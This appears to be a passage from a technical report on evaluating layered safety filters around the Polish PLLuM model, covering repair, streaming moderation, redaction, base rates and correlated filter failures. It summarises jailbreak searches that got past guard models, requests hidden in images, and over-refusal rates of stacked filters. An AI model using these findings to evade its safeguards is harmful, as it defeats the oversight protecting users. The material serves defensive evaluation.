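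For PLLuM, it makes sense to start with self-revision and add a separate corrector only if tests show that the model corrects its own answers poorly. Correction may be more valuable for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools, because one blocked action can end a task. *AgentBoundary* (2026) tested a corrector that rewrites an agent's reasoning before its next action. The corrector made agents more useful in all ten configurations and kept or improved their safety on covertly malicious tasks in eight. A system that blocked unsafe tool calls also improved safety but made agents less useful on difficult harmless tasks.

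### Streaming and delay

Many chatbots stream their answers, so users can start reading before the model has finished. When Guard streams an answer sentence by sentence, it stops at the first violation and sends a refusal. Kocoń and colleagues disabled repair in this mode because the user may already have received earlier parts of the answer. The user's program would have to delete text from the screen to rewrite those parts.

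*Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) describes streaming as "an irreversible sequence of release decisions". A filter might recognise a recipe for poison at the fifth sentence, after the user has received the first four. Checking the whole answer before showing it prevents this, but the user has to wait. According to *Predict, Don't React* (2026), most deployed filters still work on complete texts.

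*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how long a guard model that takes 36 milliseconds per check would delay an average answer of 160 tokens, split into 16 pieces. One check at the end adds 36 milliseconds, and pausing the main model to check each piece adds 576. Checking each piece while the main model writes the next also adds only 36 milliseconds, provided the main model writes no faster than 160 tokens per second.

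These figures count only the time the checks add. At 40 tokens per second, the answer takes four seconds to write, and a service that checks the whole answer shows nothing until then. With streaming, the first piece could appear after about 0.3 seconds. If the model has to rewrite the whole answer, the wait doubles to about eight seconds. Only flagged answers need repair, so most users would wait four seconds.

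Streaming also makes false alarms more likely, because a filter that checks an answer 16 times has 16 chances to flag it wrongly. If each check had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 15% of harmless answers would trigger at least one. Unfinished text also looks different from complete answers, and *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) found that filters trained on complete answers were less accurate on it. In a test by Yu and colleagues that included models' reasoning, Llama Guard 3 flagged 59% of safe responses at some point. Their own filter, trained partly on unfinished answers, wrongly flagged an average of 7.4% across five test sets and caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences.

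A streaming service can avoid Guard's limitation by repairing text before releasing it. *Stream Aligner* (2025) uses a separate model to copy or correct each sentence before the main model continues, so the rest of the answer follows from the corrected version. In *Sanitize Your Responses*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) have the main model correct its own output. Their software holds back the most recent tokens while a small classifier scores the model's activations for harm and averages the scores over several tokens. If the average gets too high, the software deletes the held-back tokens, inserts a repair prompt and makes the model continue from the text already released. The held-back text has to be long enough to contain the start of the harmful passage.

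Fu and colleagues tested this method on privacy leaks in four models. The table shows average scores, where lower is better for leaks and higher is better for usefulness. Self-Defense is an existing method in which the model reviews its finished answer:

| Test | No protection | Self-Defense | Repair during streaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking private examples from the prompt | 48.3 | 18.1 | 7.9 |
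| Inferring personal traits from comments | 45.0 | 22.1 | 3.0 |
| Repeating details from earlier conversations | 28.8 | 8.6 | 1.7 |
| Usefulness in general conversation (out of 10) | 7.05 | 6.20 | 7.04 |
| Usefulness when learning from examples | 43.4 | 14.3 | 42.0 |

Streaming repair leaked less and barely reduced usefulness. It increased computing overhead by 2% and latency by 8%. However, it was tested only on privacy, and its classifier needs the model's activations. Guard receives only text, so PLLuM would have to build such a classifier into the software that runs the model.

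There is also some evidence that intervening early gives better answers. In *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025), a single rewrite by GPT-4o made image-and-text models' answers safer, but the paper's own method, which controls the answer during generation, did better and led to fewer refusals.

### Replacing personal details

Guard uses a detector based on Presidio, an open-source tool for finding personal data. It searches prompts and answers for names, addresses, phone numbers, email addresses and national identification numbers, and replaces them with placeholders such as "PERSON". It runs before the other filters and the repair loop. Each operator can adjust how detailed the replacement is.

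In the town hall example, the finished complaint letter would therefore have "PERSON" where the neighbour's name should be. Kocoń and colleagues don't describe a step that puts the name back. A service could keep a temporary list of what each placeholder stands for and restore the details for the user who supplied them. It should also exempt the town hall's own contact details from replacement, or a resident who asks for the registry office's telephone number may get a placeholder.

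Redaction can't guarantee compliance with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, or the AI Act, although Kocoń and colleagues write that this module does so "for all downstream processing". A detector will miss some names, and a text can identify someone without naming them, for instance as the only dentist in a particular village. In tests by Fu and colleagues, models correctly inferred personal traits from 45% of the original comments and from 18% after GPT-4 had anonymised them. Replacing only names would probably leave more clues, because GPT-4 could also rewrite revealing passages.

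The GDPR also regulates more than what appears in an answer. Abhishek and colleagues point to its rules on consent and on using data only for specified purposes. Guard has to process the neighbour's name to remove it, so the town hall needs a legal basis for that and a policy on how long it keeps the original message. If the town hall keeps a list for restoring names, that list is personal data too. The AI Act adds duties unrelated to redaction, such as publishing a summary of the training data. Removing personal details is a sensible precaution that can help an operator comply, but it doesn't meet these other requirements.

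### Correcting facts

Kocoń and colleagues also write that Guard enforces factuality, but they don't describe any check for it. The repair loop starts only when one of Guard's rules or classifiers flags something, and none of them covers factual errors. The paper mentions medical misinformation as a risk that someone could train an additional classifier to cover. If the town hall's assistant politely gives a resident the wrong deadline, none of the described filters would stop it.

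The consortium tested factuality in the models but not in Guard. A judge model rated the answers of PLLuM's non-commercial 12B chat model as factually equal to or better than reference answers on 76% of prompts, and those of the non-commercial 8x7B model on 68%. These scores are uncertain, because the judge agreed with human raters on factuality only 78% of the time.

For questions about public services, the consortium gives the model official documents and instructs it to answer only from them, cite its sources and say when it can't find an answer. This should reduce errors, but the model may not follow the instructions. A better safeguard would be to adapt one of the consortium's evaluation methods, in which a judge model splits an answer into statements and searches the documents for a quotation that supports each one. Guard could send unsupported statements back for repair, though the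 extra model calls would make every answer slower.

Repairing facts is riskier than removing insults, because the model may replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Xia (2026), in *Guarded Repair for Harm-Aware Post-hoc Replacement of LLM Mathematical Reasoning*, had a stronger model solve every problem again in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. This made 47 correct answers wrong and lowered overall accuracy to 93.03%. Xia's system accepts a changed answer only if fixed, rule-based checks support it, which reduced these errors but didn't eliminate them. Guard could apply a similar rule to deadlines by accepting a new date only if it appears in the cited document. This would keep out invented dates but wouldn't prove that an accepted date was the right one.

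## Testing what the filters add

Filters and correction steps slow down answers and block some harmless ones, so a developer needs to know how much harm they prevent. Testing the whole service isn't enough to measure this. The service may look safe because its filter works, or because the model itself refuses most dangerous requests. People who download the weights need to know which, since they may run the model without the filter.

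### PLLuM's end-to-end scores

An independent ethics board wrote 1,600 test items for PLLuM: 1,000 requests that the assistant should refuse and 600 that it should answer. According to Kocoń and colleagues, the consortium never trained on these items and regularly tested the entire stack with them. The last round before the project ended gave these scores:

| Items | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
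|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompts | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Adversarial prompts | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The two rows probably describe one test of all 1,600 items, scored once for recognising allowed requests and once for recognising disallowed ones. The paper calls the rows subsets, but a test on neutral prompts alone would give a precision of 1, not 0.89, because every prompt accepted as neutral would be neutral. If there was a single test, the stack stopped about 920 of the 1,000 disallowed requests and wrongly stopped about 30 of the 600 allowed ones. These counts reproduce all the printed scores to within about 0.01.

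With this many items, chance alone could shift either recall figure by a little under two percentage points. A bigger concern is that the consortium used the same items repeatedly. Even without training on them, its developers could have adjusted rules and thresholds after each round, which would inflate the final scores. Linguists also attacked the system by hand with new prompts in every release cycle. That is a better check, but the paper doesn't give the results.

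It is also unclear what the scores measure, because Kocoń and colleagues don't name the model behind Guard or explain how they scored answers that Guard repaired. If they counted the model's own refusals as successes, some of the 920 are due to the model rather than Guard.

### The missing baseline

Kocoń and colleagues conclude that Guard reduces unsafe answers "by an order of magnitude" while maintaining 94% helpfulness on harmless queries. They don't report the test needed to show this reduction, which would be to send the same prompts to the same model with and without Guard and count the unsafe answers each time.

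The claim may come from the recall figure. If Guard stops 920 of 1,000 disallowed requests, 80 get through, which is 12.5 times fewer. But this assumes that without Guard all 1,000 requests would have produced harmful answers, and a model with good safety alignment would have refused most of them.

The difference is large for PLLuM. In a separate test with other prompts, the non-commercial 12B model gave harmful answers to 78% of harmful prompts before safety alignment and to about 1% afterwards. Suppose these rates also held for the ethics board's items, and Guard stopped 92% of the requests that would have led to harmful answers:

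| Model behind Guard | Harmful answers without Guard | Harmful answers with Guard | Prevented by Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model that never refuses | 1,000 | 80 | 920 |
| PLLuM 12B before safety alignment | 776 | 62 | 714 |
| PLLuM 12B after safety alignment | 10 | 1 | 9 |

The example assumes the same 12.5-fold reduction in every row, but the number of harmful answers prevented falls from 920 to 9. The ratio itself is doubtful for the aligned model, because the ten requests that get past its alignment may be unusually well disguised. Guard missed 80 requests in the consortium's test, and all ten could be among them.

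The 94% figure matches the accuracy in the neutral row, so it probably measures how often the stack made the right decision, not how useful the answers were. Without any filter, the aligned 12B model refused about 3% of harmless prompts. If Guard blocks 5% of the rest, the combined false refusal rate is about 8%. For every 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, Guard would then prevent about nine harmful answers and block about 48 harmless requests.

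That could still be a good tradeoff for a public service, where one harmful answer may matter more than several unnecessary refusals. Guard also replaces personal data, which these figures don't measure. But its filters seem much more useful for PLLuM's instruction models, which haven't had safety alignment, than for the chat models.

### Counting blocks and refusals separately

In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured how many of a service's refusals came from its guard model. They placed guard models in front of language models that accept both text and images. When a guard blocks a request, it returns a fixed refusal text and the language model never receives the request, so each refusal comes from either the guard or the language model.

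The team counted a response as a guard block only if it matched the fixed text exactly. A looser comparison could have counted some of the model's refusals as blocks, since refusals tend to sound alike. A separate judge model then identified refusals among the remaining responses. With B blocks by the guard and R refusals by the model, the guard's share is

S = B / (B + R)

This requires no new answers, so developers can also apply it to old tests if they saved the responses.

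The main experiment used WildGuard, a guard model that reads only text, in front of two open-weight models, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B. Each test had 100 harmful prompts, and only what the guard could read changed:

| What the guard read | Blocks by the guard | Refusals by the model | Guard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, because the request was in an image | 0 | All | 0% |
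| The disguised request that the user sent | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The 99% result can't occur on a real service, because a guard there doesn't have the text the attacker has hidden. Evaluators can give a guard that text by accident, because some test sets store the plain and disguised versions of a request side by side and a program can easily pass the wrong one. Zhang and colleagues found this risk in several published test programs, but the only inflated score they could point to came from their own experiments.

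A guard's share of refusals is also different from the harm it prevents. In four tests, covering two models and two kinds of disguise, WildGuard blocked 116 of 400 disguised requests, but harmful answers fell by only 59, from 207 to 148. About half of its blocks therefore made no difference to safety, presumably because the model would have refused or given a harmless answer anyway. When the guard could read the plain requests, harmful answers fell to four. An evaluator who mistakenly tested it this way would credit it with preventing 203 harmful answers, more than three times the realistic figure.

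A service can be safe even if its guard produces 0% of its refusals. Of 100 requests hidden in images, InternVL3-8B with a text-only guard refused 91, and the guard produced none of those refusals. With a guard that can read images, the service refused all 100, and the guard produced 99 of the refusals.

The difference became obvious with Pixtral-12B, which often answers such requests. Attacks on it succeeded 60% of the time without a guard, 59% and 61% with two text-only guards, and 2% with the guard that reads images. An operator might not discover that a filter doesn't work until it switches models, so a town hall should repeat its tests whenever it changes the model behind Guard.

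Developers can measure an output filter's contribution even more directly. The model writes each answer before Guard checks it, so developers can save the draft and have people label whether the user would have received something harmful without the filter. Prompts that Guard blocks never reach the model, so developers have to run them through the model in a separate test. Exact matching also misses repaired answers because they have no fixed wording, so Guard would need to log every repair.

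### Turning off one stage

Developers often test a layer by turning it off and counting how many more attacks succeed. The result can be misleading when one layer's output determines what the next layer receives.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) demonstrated this in *Deletion Is Not Substitution* on BARBICAN, a gateway from their own research group. It looks for hidden instructions in the text that AI agents exchange with software tools. Checks that need little computation settle the clear cases, and a small classifier examines the uncertain ones. In a test with 25,000 prompts, 7,453 went to the classifier.

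Turning the classifier off changed between 12 and 674 of the gateway's decisions, depending on how "off" was defined. The researchers then left the classifier in place but replaced its verdicts with a fixed one, and found that the verdicts could change at most 152 decisions. All 152 prompts were attacks, and the classifier could only change the outcome by letting them through. The gateway would therefore have been at least as accurate if a program that labelled every prompt malicious had replaced the classifier.

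The classifier had little influence because BARBICAN blocks almost everything that remains uncertain. The classifier labelled 1,342 prompts harmless, but the gateway blocked 1,330 of them anyway. Using a much stronger classifier barely changed the results. A developer who looked only at the classifier's accuracy might have spent months improving a part that had little effect on the results.

The same problem can affect a service that uses a small classifier to select suspicious answers for a reasoning model to check. Suppose the classifier selects 100 answers, of which 90 are harmful. If the service delivers all 100 when the reasoning model is off, the test will attribute up to 90 blocked harmful answers to that model. If the service blocks all 100, the only benefit the test can attribute to the model is the release of up to ten harmless answers. The developer should report which rule applied,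 and also run the test with the reasoning model's verdict fixed at "safe" and then at "unsafe". Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş examined 19 layered defences and found that 16 of the evaluations removed or isolated components, but none used fixed verdicts.

The order in which developers add layers also affects how much each one appears to contribute. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) describes a research assistant with guards at several stages. The share of harmful requests it handled safely rose from 32% to 45% with a guard on prompts, to 48% with another on the research plan, and to 54% with all the guards. The prompt guard was added first and shows the largest gain, but later guards might have caught some of the same requests without it.

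False refusals also fell from 14% to 6% with the prompt guard in place. A filter that only blocks prompts can't make a model refuse fewer of them, so unless the drop was due to chance, the guard must have changed the system in some other way. Developers therefore shouldn't assume that a new layer leaves the others unaffected.

### False alarms in ordinary traffic

Most requests to a town hall are harmless, unlike most of PLLuM's test items. Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests, 1% of them harmful, and its filter blocks 92% of the harmful requests (its recall) and 6% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate). These rates are illustrative but close to the scores of PLLuM's stack.

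The filter blocks 920 of the 1,000 harmful requests and misses 80. It also blocks 5,940 of the 99,000 harmless ones. Of its 6,860 blocks, only about 13% are correct. In general, if π is the share of requests that are harmful, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

At different values of π, the same filter gives these results:

| Share of requests that are harmful | Correct blocks | Misses | Wrong blocks | Precision |
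|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92 | 8 | 5,994 | 1.5% |
| 1% | 920 | 80 | 5,940 | 13% |
| 8% | 7,360 | 640 | 5,520 | 57% |
| 62.5%, as in PLLuM's test | 57,500 | 5,000 | 2,250 | 96% |

People who overlook this effect commit the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests monitors that try to predict unethical behaviour by language models, accounts for the effect by calculating precision at an assumed base rate of 8%. At that rate, two of the models tested as monitors had a precision below 50%, so most of their alarms would be false.

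The best evidence on Polish traffic comes from 3,000 random prompts that Wróbel and colleagues used to compare guard models. Bielik Guard correctly flagged 66 of them, so at least 2% were harmful by its definitions, which include vulgar language. A town hall may well receive a lower share of harmful prompts, since people probably behave differently there than with a general chatbot.

If 1% of traffic is harmful and a filter catches 92% of it, the false-positive rate has to be below about 0.9% for at least half of the blocks to be correct. This is achievable for Polish. Wróbel and colleagues measured false-positive rates of 0.6% for the small version of Bielik Guard, 4.7% for HerBERT-PL-Guard and 17% for Qwen3Guard. But they couldn't measure recall on the same prompts, and a filter can always lower its false-positive rate by flagging less.

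At a false-positive rate of 6%, a resident who asked ten harmless questions would have a 46% chance of having at least one wrongly blocked, if false alarms were independent.

Test sets with very little harmless text can make a useless filter score well. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, trained another Polish guard model and tested it on the set of 520 prompts that Bielik Guard's developers had also used. Because 97% of the prompts involved crime, a classifier that labelled every text as crime and nothing else would have an F1 of 0.91. When the team set their model's thresholds on this data, it flagged every safe text as crime. Adding safe text to the data fixed this but reduced recall on the harmful prompts.

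### China's numerical pass marks

China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), sets numerical targets for generative AI services. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued it in April 2025, and it took effect that November. The "T" in its number means it is recommended.

| Subject | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
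|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | Random sample before and after collection | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Filtered training data, checked by people | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Filtered training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Keyword list | None | At least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly |
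| The model's answers | 1,000 test questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The main requirements include only the limit for data sources and the 90% mark for answers. The other marks are in an appendix of reference methods.

A pass would show that a model met these targets under the standard's definition of harm. That definition has 31 categories, including subversion of state power, discrimination, copyright infringement and breaches of privacy. A Polish town hall would share some of these concerns, but it wouldn't want its assistant to treat criticism of the government as harmful.

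A pass would show very little about the filters. The standard defines model-generated content as the model's direct output before any other processing, so the 90% mark applies to the model without filters. Providers must also check user input with keywords, classifiers or other means, but the standard doesn't set how many harmful messages these checks must catch. The keyword target measures the number of keywords rather than how well they work, and the much shorter *Deep Ignorance* word list still caught nearly all the relevant documents in a test.

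Testing the model without filters is useful for open weights, because that is what people download. The 90% pass mark is low, since it allows 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000, and it is an average across all categories. In a bank of 2,000 questions, as few as 50 may cover a given political or discrimination risk. A model could fail every question on three such risks and still score about 92%.

The pass marks for refusals have the same base-rate problem as filters. If 1% of 100,000 requests are harmful, a model that refuses 95% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones makes 950 correct refusals and 4,950 wrong ones. The model passes, although about five out of six of its refusals are mistakes. Even so, the mark for harmless requests isn't trivial to meet. In the consortium's own tests, two of the four PLLuM chat models refused slightly more than 5% of harmless prompts, and a third refused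 almost 9%.

### A minimum test

A developer should test the model without filters, with each layer alone and with all the layers together, using both harmful and harmless prompts every time. The results for a stack with two filters might look like this invented example:

| Configuration | Harmful answers to 1,000 harmful prompts | Refusals and blocks on 1,000 harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 300 | 20 |
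| Model and prompt check | 120 | 50 |
| Model and output check | 60 | 50 |
| Model and both checks | 40 | 80 |

The prompt check prevents 180 harmful answers on its own, but only 20 more if the output check is already running. A developer deciding whether to keep both should use the smaller number. Adding the prompt check also blocks another 30 harmless prompts per 1,000. If only 1% of real requests are harmful, it blocks about 150 more harmless requests for each additional harmful answer it prevents.

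*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) uses part of this design. It compares a model alone, the same model with a prompt filter, and the model with both a prompt filter and an output review for prompts of intermediate risk. It doesn't test output review alone, so a developer can't tell from this comparison whether the prompt filter is still needed when outputs are reviewed.

A stack with a correction step needs one more configuration, in which the filters block flagged answers instead of sending them for repair. For filters that only block, the developer can generate one set of answers and run every filter on it. This takes less compute than generating new answers for each configuration, and it prevents random differences between answers from being mistaken for effects of the filters. Replacing personal data in prompts changes what the model receives, and correction changes what it writes,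 so both need separate runs.

The count should include only harmful answers that reach the user, because a prompt can pass a filter without producing anything harmful (*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, 2026). The judge model that labels the answers can also distort the results. In that study, the judge refused to assess 240 of 8,003 responses, and counting these refusals as safe would have lowered the measured attack success rates by 7 to 9 percentage points. People should label the responses that the judge refuses to assess.

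Some of the harmless test prompts should look dangerous. XSTest, a public test set for measuring excessive refusals, has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. The developer also needs a random sample of real requests, because difficult test prompts are poor evidence of how often the filters will block ordinary users' requests. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, results on two sets of harmless prompts differed by a factor of six.

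Every configuration needs testing on the harmless prompts because false alarms accumulate as layers are combined. *On the Generation and Mitigation of Harmful Geometry in Image-to-3D Models* (2026) reports a system whose three stages together reduced harmful output to below 1%, but the first two stages alone blocked about 11% of harmless requests. In a more extreme case, Zhang and colleagues found that the configuration with the best safety score on Google's Gemini models refused between 74% and 100% of harmless prompts.

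The developer should also make sure that none of the filters was trained on the test prompts. Górski and colleagues found that 899 of the 900 texts in the PL-Guard test were in their training data, so they dropped that test. Newly written prompts avoid the problem, but only until someone uses the results to adjust the filters.

The rarer the failures, the more prompts a test needs. A thousand harmful prompts are enough to show that a filter reduces harmful answers from 300 to 60, but too few for a PLLuM chat model that gives harmful answers to about 1% of prompts. For that model, a tenfold reduction would be a drop from about ten harmful answers to one, and one or two chance results could double or halve the measured effect. With 10,000 prompts, the drop would be from about 100 to ten, which would be much more convincing evidence for the consortium's claim.

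## Checking whether the layers fail together

A developer adds another filter hoping it will catch what the existing one misses. Safety engineers call this defence in depth and often compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an accident normally happens only if the holes line up (*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, 2025). If two filters miss the same answers, having both is little better than having one, even if each scored well in its own test.

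### When to multiply miss rates

A filter's miss rate is one minus its recall. Suppose filter A misses 10% of harmful answers and filter B misses 20%. If they fail independently, B still misses 20% of the harmful answers that A missed, so together they miss 0.10 × 0.20 = 2% of harmful answers.

If B tends to miss the same answers as A, more harmful answers get past both. For miss rates p and q,

joint miss rate = pq + φ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

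Here φ (phi) is the correlation between the two filters' misses. It is 0 if they fail independently and positive if they tend to fail together. In this example the square root is 0.12, so every 0.1 of correlation adds 1.2 percentage points:

| φ | Harmful answers that both miss | Share of A's misses that B also misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 5.6% | 56% |
| 0.585 | 9.0% | 90% |
| 0.667 | 10% | 100% |

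At a φ of 0.585, adding B lowers the share of harmful answers that get through from 10% to only 9%. At 0.667, B catches nothing that A missed. The table stops there because φ can reach 1 only if both filters have the same miss rate. As Yang explains in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), if p is the smaller rate, the upper limit is

φ_max = √(p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p)))

A φ that looks small can therefore mean complete overlap. In separate tests, PLLuM's aligned 12B model gave harmful answers to about 1% of harmful prompts, and Guard missed about 8% of disallowed requests. At these rates, if the model's alignment is one layer and Guard is the other, φ can't exceed 0.34. If the layers failed independently, about one harmful answer per 1,000 harmful prompts would get past both. At a φ of 0.34, all ten of the model's harmful answers per 1,000 prompts would get through, and Guard would add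 nothing. The consortium hasn't published a φ for this pair. It would help if developers also reported the figure in the table's last column, which is easier to interpret.

### Seven safeguards around one model

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, a study from August 2026, measured how often jailbreak defences fail together. The team placed seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open-weight chat model. They chose it for its weak safety training, because a model that rarely gives harmful answers would have produced too few failures to compare.

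An automated search rewrote each of 100 harmful requests to get past a particular safeguard. The team ran the search against each of the seven safeguards and against the unprotected model, which gave 800 final prompts, and then tested every safeguard on all 800:

| Safeguard | How it works | Prompts blocked | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0 | 73.5% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text to which the chat model assigns a low probability | 0 | 73.5% |
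| Early-layer probe | Classifies the chat model's activations in an early layer | 0 | 73.5% |
| Token-anomaly check | Looks for unusual tokens without using a model | 7 | 72.8% |
| Middle-layer probe | Classifies the activations in a middle layer | 30 | 71.1% |
| Refusal prompt | Adds instructions that encourage refusals | Not applicable | 71.3% |
| Perturbation vote | Answers four altered copies of the prompt and returns an answer from the majority | Not applicable | 57.0% |
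| Guard model | Checks prompts and answers with an 8-billion-parameter classifier | 786 | 1.4% |

The guard model did nearly all the blocking. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked nothing, so every harmful answer that got past one also got past the other, and their φ was 1. Any two filters that block nothing will have the same result, so this doesn't show that they share a weakness. Comparison with the unprotected model makes this obvious, and the team recommends including that comparison in every such test.

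The 0.585 in the earlier example is the study's average for the fifteen pairs that don't include the guard model. The search attacked each safeguard separately, so this average measures whether the same harmful *requests* could get past both, in whatever wording worked. It differs slightly from the φ in the formula, which requires both safeguards to receive the same prompts. Two runs of the search against the unprotected model agreed at 0.620, and no pair of safeguards exceeded that by more than 0.026, which is well within random variation. The study therefore found no evidence that any particular pair shares a weakness, although the safeguards clearly didn't fail independently.

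The team also attacked complete stacks. Without the guard model, the other six safeguards together let through harmful answers to 57% of requests, compared with 65% for the best of the six alone. The rate predicted by combining the results of the separate attacks was 47%, so the stack achieved less than half of the expected improvement. With the guard model included, the full stack let through 2.3%, too close to the guard model's own 3.0% to count as an improvement.

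The extra layers also made the system refuse more harmless prompts. On 100 harmless prompts written to resemble the harmful ones, the unprotected model refused 8%, adding the guard model raised this to 26%, and the full stack refused 83%. The stack refused 23 prompts that no safeguard had refused on its own, because some safeguards change the text that others receive. Against this search, the guard model alone was clearly the better choice.

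However, when a language model rewrote the requests, the guard model let through 19%, compared with 3% in the original search, even though the rewriting attack tried only about a thirtieth as many prompts. A developer who had tested only the original search would have been far too confident in the guard model.

### Difficult prompts

Two filters can fail together even if they have no flaw in common, because some harmful answers are hard for any filter to recognise. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 harmful answers are hard to catch and 800 are easy:

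| | Hard answers (200) | Easy answers (800) | All answers (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misses | 84 (42%) | 16 (2%) | 100 (10%) |
| B misses | 160 (80%) | 40 (5%) | 200 (20%) |
| Both miss | 67 | 1 | 68 (6.8%) |

Within each group, the filters fail independently. They miss 42% and 80% of the hard answers, so both miss about 34% of them, or 67 of 200. Yet over all the answers, both filters miss 68 rather than the 20 expected if they failed independently. The correlation between their misses (φ) is 0.4.

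In the August study, request difficulty explained much of the correlation. The team measured difficulty by how often each request succeeded against the unprotected model, and controlling for it reduced the average φ from 0.585 to 0.171. In a repeat on Llama-2-7B, which refuses far more readily, φ fell only from 0.285 to 0.187.

The cause of a shared failure affects what the developer should do, though not how many harmful answers users receive. If both filters fail on a slang term missing from their training data, the developer can add examples of it. If some answers are hard for every text classifier, adding another one won't help much, but a different kind of check, such as a program that decodes Base64, might.

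### Fixed rules and model judges

Yang's October 2026 study tested whether rules and language models fail independently. Its layers check each action an AI agent is about to take, such as deleting a database. One layer is a set of 174 fixed text patterns. The other four are language models acting as judges, one from OpenAI and three from Anthropic. The test had 1,119 actions, and the layers should have stopped 560 of them.

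| Pair | Separate miss rates | Joint rate if independent | Measured joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

To make such results easier to compare, Yang calculates how many independent layers would have the same joint miss rate:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. For the two judges, n = ln(0.052) / ln(0.105) ≈ 1.3, so the pair is equivalent to 1.3 independent layers. The rules combined with one judge were equivalent to about two. Both judges in the table came from Anthropic, but judges from different companies also tended to miss the same actions, including a fifth judge, from DeepSeek, that Yang added later.

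Yang found no correlation between the rules' misses and the judges' misses but didn't establish that the two layers fail independently. The rules and judges missed the same action so rarely that the estimates were very imprecise. For one judge, the odds of missing an action the rules had missed could have been anywhere from a third to ten times the odds of missing one the rules had caught. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) still lists as an open question whether the layers protecting AI agents are independent enough for defence in depth.

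There are other reasons for caution. The rules came from Yang's own project, and 473 of the 560 harmful actions came from collections that the project had used to tune or extend them. On the other 87, the rules missed 53%. Even an independent layer that weak lets through about half of what its partner misses. In a test on another team's data, where every layer missed most of the harmful actions, the rules' and judges' misses were about midway between independence and complete overlap. Nobody in the study adapted the actions to get past the layers, either.

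A developer who already uses three judges may gain more by adding rules than by adding a fourth judge. Alone, the rules and a typical judge had similar miss rates, at 14% and 13%. But when Yang added each to a group of three judges, the rules caught an average of about 22 harmful actions that all three had missed, while a fourth judge caught about six. These figures count an action as missed if a layer only referred it to a person. If a referral counts as a catch, the averages are about eight and five, so the rules' advantage depends partly on whether anyone reviews the referrals.

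Yang also added patterns for cloud software to the rule layer. This lowered the layer's miss rate from 14% to 11%, but the new patterns caught nothing that the groups of three judges had missed. A developer should therefore choose an additional filter by testing it on the harmful answers that get past the existing ones, rather than by its overall recall.

These results give some support to Guard's combination of rules and classifiers. But the two mostly detect different things, so the harmful-content classifier may be the only layer in Guard that can catch instructions for making poison.

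### Shared models, data and languages

Adding more language models quickly stops helping if they make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. If k judges have an average correlation of φ̄ between their errors, the number of independent votes they are worth is

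n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ̄)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1 / 0.391 ≈ 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

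The result is a reason for caution when combining several large guard models or using a panel of models to label test answers, although the task wasn't safety filtering. The three-model vote behind the *TRACE* labels, for example, may provide considerably less evidence than three independent judgments would.

It is unclear how much of this overlap comes from how hard the questions are. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about a question, and found that it explained between 7% and 34% of the gap between the panel and truly independent judges. Yang estimated that difficulty caused between 32% and 62% of the judges' joint failures, depending on the method. A question that divides people isn't necessarily hard for a language model, so Kohli's measure could easily have missed some of the effect.

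In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D name two likely causes of shared failures. Layers from the same model family can fail on the same input, and layers can perform poorly in the same language. Their example is a message in Telugu, an Indian language, typed in Latin letters. If the prompt classifier can't process it correctly, the output classifier probably can't either. A Polish service could have the same problem with messages in Silesian or Ukrainian. Guard's three classifiers also all run on HerBERT, so a misspelling that HerBERT handles badly could affect all of them at once.

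Layers can also share errors if the same people label their training data. For PLLuM's alignment data, Kocoń and colleagues gave all sensitive prompts to specially trained annotators at NASK. A NASK team also built HerBERT-PL-Guard, partly from PLLuM's answers. A town hall that used this filter with a PLLuM chat model might therefore have two layers based on the same judgement of what counts as harmful. Bielik Guard could be a better second check because volunteers labelled its data, but nobody has published measurements of either combination.

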